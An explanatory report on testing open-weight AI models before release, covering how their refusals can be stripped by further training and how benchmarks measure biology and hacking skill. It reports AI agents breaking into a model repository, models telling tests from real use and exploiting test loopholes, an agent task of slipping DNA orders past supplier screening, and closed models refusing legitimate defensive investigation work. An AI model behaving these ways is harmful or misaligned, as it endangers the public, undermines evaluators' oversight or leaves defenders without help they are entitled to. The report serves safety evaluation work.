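# Safety testing of open-weight AI models before release: harmful tasks, accessibility and the removal of safeguards

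## Why do open-weight models need a different safety test?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has released its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model produces. Examples include Meta's Llama models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the models of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. A closed-weight model such as Anthropic's Claude stays on computers that its developer controls, and people use it through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. Many releases that companies advertise as open leave out the training data or the full code (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*), so outsiders can use and alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack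 oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compared a closed model to a helper whose company controls all your dealings with it, and an open-weight model to one "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with."

There are good reasons to release a model's weights. Some safety research is impossible without them. Users can adapt the model to a language or trade that its developer neglected, and can run it where sensitive data must stay on site. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. The European bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* People who depend on a downloaded model don't have to worry that a company will change or discontinue it.

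Whether open-weight models help defenders is more disputed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. Advanced closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate because they misclassified the work as an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead. That July, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing in part that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

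### Safeguards inside the weights and around them

A safeguard, or guardrail, is anything meant to stop a model from helping people cause harm. Downloading a model copies the safeguards built into its weights, but not those that depend on the software and staff around it.

A language model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each weight is the strength of one connection between them. Developers set the weights in stages, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training gives the model most of its knowledge, including whatever the training data contained about pathogens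 or breaking into computers, unless the developer filtered it out.

Post-training comes next and needs far less computing power. The developer shapes how the model responds, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Part of this stage, safety fine-tuning, teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, but it does not reliably erase what the model learned in pre-training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that developers find it hard to remove knowledge once a model has absorbed it. A model that refuses to explain something may therefore still be able to explain it.

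Companies that serve closed models put them inside a larger system (ChatGPT, for example, is the system around GPT-5) that adds protections beyond the model's own refusals. A filter checks each request and answer and blocks the dangerous ones. Monitoring software scans many conversations for patterns of abuse. The company can also check who its customers are and ban accounts that break the rules.

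These safeguards do not bind anyone who downloads the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside its model, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable, and a person running the model at home can simply never switch the filter on. Monitoring and bans need a company between the user and the model, and after a download there is none. A joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), argues that openness alone does not determine a system's risk, because whoever runs the model can supply the missing controls. That is sound advice for a bank, but it does not help with users who want to remove the controls.

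### What changes when the weights are public

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. A developer in that position can stop offering the file, which slows its spread, or release a safer successor and hope that people switch, but the existing copies keep working. A company can open a closed model whenever it likes, so a mistaken decision to hold back only causes a delay.

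Control over the model also passes to the user. Anyone with the weights and some skill can train the model further, or edit it directly, until it stops refusing. Licences forbid much of this, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that developers can enforce them, and cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, observes that one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download, including attackers who lack the skill to do it themselves. Further training on harmless, commonly used data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals by accident.

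Closed models can also be made to give harmful answers. People trick them with cleverly worded prompts, and some providers let customers fine-tune a model, which can undo its safety training. But the fine-tuned model stays on the provider's computers, so the provider can still watch what customers do, keep its guardrails in place and revoke access.

The last loss, and perhaps the least obvious, is the developer's ability to see how people use the model. After people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts involved and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do so because the conversations ran through its own systems. The developer of an open-weight model mostly cannot see such conversations. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals, such as altered copies that people post publicly and patterns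 of abuse on comparable closed models, but concede that these do not fully replace the lost visibility.

The developer of a closed model can keep testing it after launch, using evidence from real users, and patch any problems. With an open-weight model, nearly everything depends on what the developer finds out before release. But Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

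### The trouble with counting refusals

The most obvious safety test is to send a model many harmful requests and record its refusal rate, the share that it declines. This is useful for a closed model because the public will use the same model that was tested, with further safeguards around it.

Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, ran a test of this kind on more than 130 models. It scores models out of 100 on how consistently they refuse requests that a terrorist might make, with more weight on more serious subjects. Open-weight and closed models scored similarly, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, scored 97. A version of the same model that someone had altered to stop it refusing scored about 3. The 97 was accurate for the version Meta published but didn't indicate how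 the altered version would behave, and anyone could get the altered version just as easily.

The benchmark records whether a model gives the user what they asked for, not whether a person could act on it, so the 3 does not measure danger. A small model may answer every question about explosives and get the chemistry wrong. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face made a related objection to treating stripped models as harmful in themselves, because refusals also block legitimate work, as his company discovered during the break-in. A refusal rate therefore does not show whether an open-weight model is safe or dangerous.

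In CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test*, Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, distinguishes a model's disposition, meaning its willingness to help, from its latent capability, meaning what it could contribute if it were willing. He thinks developers can most fairly be held to account for guardrails, because they can test and improve them from one release to the next. He has a point, since plenty of people will download the official version and never alter it, and refusals do affect them. But the worst outcome depends on the people who do alter the model, and a tester learns very little from a capable model's refusals about what it would do for them.

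Recent guidance converges on testing altered versions of open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that auditors cannot assess what modification could do by looking only at requests and answers, and it calls for worst-case tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise requires an analysis of the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning, which is further training that removes refusals and raises the model's skill in a dangerous field. Tse and colleagues say a developer should assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights, regardless of how the released version behaves.

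### Three questions, and the terms for answering them

In July 2026 the American AI company Thinking Machines, which had just released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, outlined such a test. It said a developer should find out what harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes its guardrails. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes safety testing as an "imperfect but essential proxy" for real-world capability in dangerous domains. It is a proxy because testers cannot responsibly have a volunteer build a weapon to see whether the model helps.

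The questions depend on one another. If the guardrails are easy to remove, the list of harmful tasks has to be based on what the model can do without them. The post does not define "accessible", but a useful definition is how little money, time, skill and hardware a person needs to obtain the harmful capability. The largest open-weight models need expensive computers and some expertise to run, so a smaller model with the same dangerous skill would make it available to many more people. Thinking Machines has a stake in the issue because it releases open-weight models and offers a fine-tuning service. It says its framework is not a complete release standard, and it leaves open, for example, what evidence should be enough to move from one stage of access to the next.

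Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other resources they have. If 30 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory exercise with a model's help, and 25 out of 100 complete it with a search engine, the uplift is five percentage points, even if the model's answers looked impressive.

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, and too little of it makes a model look safer than it is. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says its results probably underestimate the open-weight models slightly, because the testers made no special effort to optimise them for the tasks.

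A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, that triggers stronger precautions. OpenAI calls one of its thresholds "High". *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, a paper from OpenAI, reported that even a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than the company's closed model o3, which was itself below High for biological risk. Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for the released version of an open-weight model than for a closed model. This makes good sense if testers have measured only the released version. If they have already trained the model to be more dangerous, as an attacker might, the score already accounts for part of the safety margin that a lower threshold provides. There is still reason for caution, because the developer can't choose who gets the model.

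Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and sources already allow. A model that explains a known attack no better than several others already on Hugging Face adds very little. Absolute risk is the risk that a model poses by its own capability, whatever else is available. The same model could pose a high absolute risk if a novice could carry out the attack with a clear explanation. Thinking Machines released Inkling mainly on a judgement of marginal risk. The weakness of this approach is that the baseline changes as new models are released. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each looks acceptable by itself. A developer who compares a new model only with what is already downloadable will not notice how far the total has risen.

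## Which harmful tasks should be tested, and how are biological and chemical ones tested safely?

Testers have time to try only a few of the harmful tasks a general-purpose model could attempt. They usually choose these tasks from a threat model, which describes who might misuse the model, what harm they could cause, and which steps they would have to complete. OpenAI's definition of "High" capability in biology contains most of a threat model. According to its worst-case study of gpt-oss, a model reaches High if it gives novices enough extra help to create known biological threats. The attacker is a novice and the threat is one that experts already understand, so the tests should concentrate on whatever stops novices from producing it.

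The tests a model needs depend on who might misuse it. A model that explains how to fix a failed experiment would be far more useful to a novice than to a government laboratory, which already employs people who can fix one. Anthropic divides its biology tests between two capability thresholds, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). For the lower threshold, it tests whether Claude can help people with little expertise through the core steps of making a biological threat. For the higher one, it tests whether Claude could substantially speed up advanced or state-scale research, using creative biology problems among other tasks.

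### From a threat model to a test

Most serious attacks take several steps, all of which must succeed. Suppose an attack has four independent steps, and a novice has a 90% chance of completing each of the first three but only a 10% chance of completing the fourth. The chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 7%. A model that made one of the easy steps certain would raise this to about 8%, while a model that raised the hard step from 10% to 50% would raise it to about 36%. Testers therefore learn the most by testing whether a model helps with bottlenecks, the steps where attackers usually fail.

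OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous biological agents, to find the bottlenecks in creating a biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they divided the process into five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and wrote questions about the points where a lack of tacit knowledge would hold an attacker back. Tacit knowledge is practical know-how that people acquire by doing the work or from colleagues, and rarely write down.

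*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends basing threat models on both past attempts at bioterrorism and what new technology may make possible. It also recommends choosing tasks that match successive steps of a single pathway, so that testers can estimate whether a model could help with all of it. Covering a whole pathway is difficult, however. The benchmark covers three steps, and the paper acknowledges that others are missing. A model that does well on those three could still be useless at a fourth, and an attacker could take a different route from the one testers expected.

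After choosing a bottleneck, testers need a harmless task that takes the same skill. For example, they can describe a routine laboratory procedure that failed and ask the model what went wrong. OpenAI describes most of its biology tests as benign proxies of this kind. Such proxies are safe to run and to share with outside experts, and a model with its safeguards intact is unlikely to refuse them. But testers have to assume that a model's skill with harmless material carries over to dangerous material, and that a good written answer would help someone doing the laboratory work. Only trials with human participants can check the second assumption directly.

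### Why a few domains get most of the effort

Developers test for several kinds of harm. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the American company's first open-weight model, has separate sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and child safety. Loss of control means an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, in ways they can't easily stop. Developers also test for more common misuse, such as harassment, hateful content, privacy violations and advice on fraud or other crimes.

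For common misuse, testers mostly record whether the model refuses. For biology and hacking, they also measure what it can do. This distinction makes sense up to a point. Writing a convincing scam message takes no rare skill, and plenty of existing models can do it, so testers would learn little from a capability score about what another release adds. But very few people could carry out a biological attack, and a successful one could kill a great many, so a capable model might meaningfully increase the risk.

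OpenAI narrowed the list further when it tested gpt-oss. The company tracks three areas of severe risk: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. It did malicious fine-tuning only for the first two, because gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold for self-improvement and OpenAI thought a little more training was unlikely to change that. This is a reasonable way to limit testing, as long as someone has first measured how far the model is from the threshold.

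Common misuse may still deserve more attention for open-weight models than this ranking gives it. The effect of removing safeguards is most predictable when the user needs no expertise, and people don't need a laboratory to commit fraud or make child abuse material. Refusal tests are also unreliable, even for the released version. When asked about non-violent illicit activity, gpt-oss-120b gave no unsafe answers in OpenAI's older test set, but it avoided unsafe answers only 69% of the time in a newer set with longer, more realistic conversations.

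Chemical weapons get much less attention than biological ones, even when developers put the two in the same category. OpenAI's category is "Biological and Chemical", but all five tests it ran on gpt-oss itself concern biology. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic ran no evaluations for chemical risk, either internally or through outside testers. Some chemical tests exist, including those Reflection AI ran on Beam. But when a developer reports that a model is below its threshold for biological and chemical risk, the evidence is usually about biology.

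### What the biology tests measure

The simplest tests are multiple-choice questions. One well-known public set, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), from 2024, has sections on biology and chemistry. A computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes, and anyone can compare the results across models and years. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that closed questions with automatic marking made up about 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The weakness of multiple-choice tests is that picking the right answer from a short list is easier than producing it, and both are easier than acting on it.

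Other tests involve finding mistakes in a protocol, the written procedure for an experiment. ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, consists of questions about common published protocols. Each question contains a protocol with a serious error and describes the result of following it, and the model has to say how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the multiple-choice options from 108 of these questions, so the model had to write its own short answer. These open-ended questions are much closer to what a struggling novice would ask a model. OpenAI then gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience.

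OpenAI's tacit knowledge test, written with Gryphon Scientific, uses multiple choice again but with more obscure questions. Some answers can be learned only by tracking down whoever wrote a paper or by knowing people in the field, and others are known only to people who have tried the procedure. A high score is therefore evidence against the common reassurance that models know only what is in textbooks and that the hard part of biology isn't in them. It's weaker evidence that a model could pass this knowledge on to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask.

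Long-form questions test planning. The model writes a detailed answer about one of the five stages of creating a biological threat, and an automatic grader marks it against a rubric listing the points a good answer should contain. Unlike the protocol tests, these questions are openly about causing harm, so a model with intact safeguards usually refuses them. They are also closer to what an attacker would want to know.

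The most widely used virology test comes from SecureBio, an American nonprofit that works on biological risk. Each question in its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) describes a problem in a virology laboratory and lists several statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones. If a question has five statements and only the exact combination earns credit, a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time, because there are 31 ways to select at least one statement.

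SecureBio has also built several unpublished tests, which its *2025 in Review* presents as covering skills that matter for real misuse rather than textbook knowledge. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers the knowledge needed to work with a particular set of pathogens. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has 200 questions on basic laboratory methods. World-Class Biology has 70 open questions that only a few experts could answer, so it's more relevant to advanced programmes than to novices.

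The table below shows how human experts scored on the main tests, according to OpenAI's model card and worst-case study.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (open-ended version) | Correct an error in a published protocol | 54% (consensus), 42% (median) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correct an error in an unpublished protocol | 36.4% (80th percentile) |
| Tacit knowledge | Choose an answer that people learn mainly from experience | 80% (consensus), 63% (80th percentile) |
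| Long-form questions | Write a detailed answer about a stage of threat creation | About 20% (approximate) |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Select every correct statement about a laboratory problem | 22% (average) |

These expert baselines measure different things. A consensus score takes the most popular answer to each question and grades them as one person's answers. It tends to be high because individual mistakes cancel out. The 80th percentile is the score a strong individual reaches. On the tacit knowledge test, every model in OpenAI's comparison beat the 80th percentile and none beat the consensus, so a company could truthfully report either that its model outperforms most experts or that it scores below the expert consensus. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI's model card gives 54% as the consensus score, but its worst-case study gives the same figure as the 80th percentile.

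These baselines all come from experts, so they cannot show uplift for a novice. A model that scores well below the best experts could still answer far more questions correctly than the person asking it for help.

Open-weight models now do well on the virology questions. Reflection AI reports that, on the questions that need no images, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 scored 56.4%, Thinking Machines' Inkling scored 55.5%, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 50.5%. On the pathogen test, the leading open-weight models scored about 60%. The comparison with the experts' 22% is rough because that score comes from the full virology test, which includes images, but the gap is probably too wide for the missing images to explain.

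### Building TroubleshootingBench

OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench for the gpt-oss release after outside reviewers pressed for a protocol test that models could not have seen before. ProtocolQA relies on well-known published procedures, so a model might recognise the original and spot what was changed from memory.

OpenAI began by asking scientists with PhDs in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering to write out protocols they had personally used in the laboratory and that were not available online. If a scientist had adapted a protocol from a publication, they had to change several of its steps significantly. Each protocol had to list the precise steps, equipment and materials, so that a reader would have enough information to work out what had gone wrong.

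For each protocol, the scientist then wrote three questions. Each described the failed result of a realistic mistake in carrying out one step, such as mixing a sample badly, and the model had to identify the mistake and say how to correct it. OpenAI wanted the mistakes to involve physical technique because written instructions leave out more about technique than about anything else.

The scientists submitted more than 100 protocols. Other experts reviewed them, and OpenAI kept the best 52, which gave 156 questions. To set a baseline, another 12 scientists with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience answered one question per protocol. According to OpenAI, the models answered the same 52 questions. OpenAI treated the experts' 80th percentile score, 36.4%, as a sign that a model might be reaching a worrying level. Every model it tested scored lower, including the maliciously fine-tuned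 gpt-oss.

The low expert score shows that the questions are hard even for people who do this kind of work. But the threshold is imprecise, because only two or three of the 12 experts scored above the 80th percentile, and a different 12 could easily have produced a different threshold. The small number of questions adds to the uncertainty. If we treat the 52 questions as a random sample of those the scientists could have written, a score near 36% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points in either direction, so a model that scores 30% could be as good as a strong expert.

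Tests of this design measure whether a model can identify the step responsible for a planted mistake. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) raises a different concern about them, which is that the changes experts find plausible may differ from those scientists make in real work. A novice whose experiment has failed may have made several mistakes or none, and may not describe the result accurately. The reviewers of OpenAI's study made a similar complaint about ProtocolQA and recommended leaving it out of the company's thresholds. OpenAI kept it, arguing that no other test gave the same information and that dropping it would have left a major gap.

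### Tests in which the model does the work

Question-and-answer tests leave out much of what current models can do. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio researcher points out that the virology test covers only single question-and-answer exchanges. An AI agent, which is a model with tools such as a web browser and the ability to run code, can work through a long task and check its own results. SecureBio and others have therefore built tests in which an agent has to produce something that works.

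ABC-Bench, a benchmark from Liu and colleagues, tests an AI agent on three tasks. In the first, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a laboratory could order and join into a longer sequence. In the second, it tries to get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. In the third, it writes code for an inexpensive laboratory robot that assembles DNA. A program checks the results against fixed criteria, so no human or AI has to judge them. To limit the benchmark's danger, Liu and colleagues tested capabilities already documented in public and withheld the instructions for the task about supplier checks.

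The eight models tested included two open-weight ones, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5. Kimi K2.5 scored 75% on DNA design, 44% on the supplier checks and 73% on the robot task. Qwen3.5 scored 76%, 57% and 57% on the same tasks, and human experts averaged 33%, 22% and 20%. The two open-weight models almost never refused, while several of the latest closed models identified the purpose of the supplier-check task and refused it every time.

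The human comparison supports only limited conclusions. Between 9 and 13 biologists completed each task, for which they were paid $200 and had up to five hours. They had to write code, although a biologist would normally use dedicated design software or work by hand, and some lost marks through programming mistakes. They also worked from earlier versions of the instructions than the models did. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may have hurt the experts' performance. The results show that an open-weight model can do biological work that combines two kinds of expertise, but not that it is a better biologist than someone with a PhD.

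Liu and colleagues also tested whether success in simulation carried over to a laboratory, using o4-mini-high, a closed OpenAI model, and a standard commercial kit. A human assistant described the robot's layout to the model, ran its code and passed back any error messages. All three attempts produced the correct DNA. The model did better than it had in simulation, probably because the assistant kept returning errors until the code ran, whereas the model didn't always check its own work when running alone. A real attacker would also return the errors, so an agent that fails alone in a test may succeed with help from a patient person who understands very little of what it is doing.

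Other tests extend this approach to specialised biological software. SecureBio's ABLE tests whether a language model can use AI design tools to work on proteins. RAND, an American research institute, tested whether seven leading agents could choose the right biological tool for a task, and then studied how they used two such tools. These tests will matter more as the tools improve, because a language model that can use them may give a user abilities that neither the user nor the model has alone.

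### How the tests go wrong

A model can score too high on a test if it saw the questions, or very similar ones, during training. This is called contamination, and it is hard to avoid with public tests. OpenAI trained its maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions and on BioLP-bench, another public test, which involves finding errors in protocols, so neither could serve as a fair test of that model. Keeping questions private prevents this, but then outsiders can't examine them. Epoch AI values public benchmarks partly because readers can use example questions to judge what a score means.

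An attacker would have internet access, so testing a model without web browsing may underestimate it. But a model that can browse may find the answer key online, which shows only that it can search. OpenAI dealt with this by blocking sites likely to contain the answers, using a classifier to flag signs of cheating, and reviewing every flagged case by hand. Limits on browsing can also hide a model's ability. In ABC-Bench, agents kept looking for the manual of a commercial laboratory kit, which the human experts could easily read online but the agents' browsing tool couldn't retrieve. Liu and colleagues eventually gave the agents a copy.

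Browsing also made OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models uneven. On the long-form questions, gpt-oss could browse, while Kimi K2, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1 could not and had no additional training. These disadvantages probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so they don't undermine OpenAI's case for release. If a developer instead gave rival models more help than its own, the comparison would understate how much its model adds to existing risk.

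Automatic graders are convenient but sometimes wrong. A grader may give a high score to a fluent answer that covers everything in the rubric but contains an error that would ruin the experiment, or mark a correct solution wrong because the rubric's author did not think of it. OpenAI compared its long-form grader with a trusted biosecurity expert, then revised both the rubric and the grader. Such checks are worth doing, but a comparison with one expert provides only limited evidence that the grader is reliable.

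Readers also need to check what a grader measures. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2 and found that it answered more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the test covers compliance and detail, "not accuracy." CAISI measured detail by counting relevant keywords, so a completely wrong answer could score highly. Like a refusal rate, the result therefore reflects the model's safeguards rather than its skill in biology.

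When testers count refusals as failures, a capable model can look incapable. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form questions because it declined to answer them, but a version trained to stop refusing beat the expert baseline. Refusals also interfere with testing closed models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that when the safety nonprofit SaferAI compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.7, Claude refused so consistently that the testers could not finish their hacking benchmark.

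Liu and colleagues left refused attempts out of the average, which avoids the false zeros but does not show how well the model would have performed on those attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 58% of the DNA design attempts and received a perfect score on the rest, which may not be typical of the ones it refused. It refused every attempt at the supplier-check task, so its ability there remains unknown. SecureBio had the same problem with a pre-release model, whose frequent refusals prevented a fuller analysis of its protein-design skills.

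The better solution is to test a version that doesn't refuse. The nonprofit SecureBio obtained such a version of a leading closed model from OpenAI for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and calls it "railfree". Testers of an open-weight model don't need the developer's cooperation, because they can remove the refusals themselves. CAISI chose not to remove them from GLM-5.2, and says its safeguard results are therefore only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

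The last problem is that benchmarks become saturated, meaning that the best models score so highly that a test can no longer separate them or show how far they surpass experts. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, matched the median virologist on SecureBio's virology questions. Anthropic reports that Claude went from below world-class experts on the same test to comfortably above them within a year. By the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had outscored every human expert on SecureBio's virology, molecular biology and World-Class Biology tests.

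Saturated tests are a particular problem for developers of open-weight models, because they have relied on low scores to justify releases. A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that can't explain why a routine experiment failed probably can't guide a novice through a difficult one, but a model that can explain it may still be poor at everything else an attack requires. In 2025, OpenAI could cite protocol tests on which even its fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below the experts. The leading open-weight models now score more than twice the expert average on virology questions, so their developers can't use that test to rule out serious risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in biology and chemistry, including the smallest and cheapest, and OpenAI relies on safeguards to limit the danger. The developer of an open-weight model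 with similar abilities would need to find harder tests that the model fails, or accept that it may be dangerous without its safeguards.

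## How are hacking abilities tested, and what can open-weight models now do?

Testers can measure a model's hacking skills more directly than its biology skills. They can't let a model help someone grow a dangerous virus, but they can install real software on an isolated computer, have the model attack it, and check whether the attack worked. A short program can often check the result, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a written answer. The tests range from small puzzles to break-ins on a simulated company network, and a model that does well on one kind may do badly on another.

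### Puzzles and known flaws

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag puzzles, which hackers have long set for one another in competitions. The flag is secret text that players can read only by getting past a computer system's protections. CAISI uses 285 difficult puzzles from a training platform at Arizona State University. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts a set of 70 short tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen need only a technical background, 25 need one to three years in cybersecurity, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten.

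Short tasks show whether a model has particular skills, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. They show much less about whether it could carry out an attack, because every task is designed to have a solution.

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, each based on a known vulnerability in real software, meaning a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Z.ai describes it as a test of vulnerability discovery, but *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls it a vulnerability-reproduction benchmark. Reproducing a vulnerability means triggering a flaw that someone has already found, which is easier than finding a new one. According to CyberGym's own paper, as cited in noze's commentary *GLM-5.3* (2026), AI agents produced 759 crashes, but manual checks confirmed only nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for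 every 84 crashes.

The leading models' CyberGym scores are also now too close to rank them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5%, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), those two scored 83.8% and 83.6%. Z.ai ran each task once, and with about 1,500 tasks, chance alone could move a score by nearly two points in either direction, so the result is better described as a tie.

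### Building a working exploit

An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to make software do what the attacker wants. Epoch AI points out that an attacker must both find a vulnerability and design an exploit for it. Crashing a program proves that the vulnerability exists, but taking control of the program is usually much harder.

ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests this harder skill. It uses 41 flaws, all since fixed, in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a version of V8 that still has it, along with the patch, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The benchmark divides this work into 16 milestones. The early ones include reaching the flawed code and making it crash, and the last is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any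 code inside the program. Software checks every milestone and repeats the harder checks under varied conditions, so that a model can't pass by hard-coding an answer that worked once.

The main score is the percentage of milestones a model reaches across all 41 flaws. This partial credit shows how far a model got even when it failed to take control. But a model can get a respectable score without producing an exploit that an attacker could use to take over a browser.

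ExploitGym covers more software and gives no partial credit. According to Cheng and colleagues, it draws on 898 fixed flaws in open-source projects, V8 and the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to run code with privileges it shouldn't have and use them to retrieve a flag. An attack counts only if another AI model judges that it used the intended flaw.

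That last rule makes a large difference. Claude Mythos Preview is a closed model that Anthropic gave only to selected defenders in April 2026 because of its hacking skill. It retrieved 226 flags within the standard two hours, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw. The smaller number is the fairer measure of the assigned task, but the larger one is arguably better for judging danger, since an attacker doesn't care which flaw works.

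### Attacking a simulated network

Breaking into a company's network usually takes more than one exploit. The attacker has to explore the network, obtain passwords, move from one computer to another and recover from failed attempts. Testers study this with a cyber range, a simulated network with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit one after another.

AISI's most frequently cited cyber range, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The score is the number of steps a model completes, usually averaged over ten runs. The security firm Irregular uses a similar test, CyScenarioBench, with scenarios that draw on real incidents.

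A range is the closest of these tests to a real attack, but it is still easier. The model starts with access to the network, so the test doesn't show whether it could break in. No one is defending the network, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure the attack could be completed. When a model stops partway, AISI can't tell from its progress whether it lacked the technical skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. A low score is less reassuring if the model lost track, because an attacker might be able to fix that with better software around the model.

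### How the budget changes the score

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and every test limits how many it can use. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its short tasks, with five attempts each, and 100 million for a run on the range. A higher limit gives a model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes. When AISI repeated the short-task test with 50 million tokens and a larger set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models as before. The comparison therefore seems fairly robust, even if the scores depend on the token limit.

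Models given the same token limit can differ widely in cost. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of the range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could have run DeepSeek about 70 times and kept the best result. Repeated runs would help only if failures were partly due to chance. If DeepSeek always stops at a step it can't do, 70 runs will be no better than one.

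Time limits can also affect how models compare. Z.ai ran ExploitGym with limits of two and six hours, adjusted for how fast each model usually writes. It assumed 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Within two hours, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 105 of 869 tasks and Kimi K3 on 36. Kimi K3 needs roughly six hours to write what GLM-5.3 can write in two, and with six hours it succeeded on 70 tasks, so about half of the two-hour gap came from speed. Speed matters more to an attacker in a hurry than to someone running the model at home, who can usually wait.

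The software around the model, often called a harness or scaffold, also affects the result. It passes the model's commands to the computer, returns the output, and controls when the run ends. ExploitBench allows 300 turns, and one version of its harness encourages models that give up early to keep going. In results Cheng and colleagues described in May, Mythos Preview was the only model to achieve arbitrary code execution with the standard harness. One other model achieved it on two of the 41 flaws with its own private harness, but on none with the standard one.

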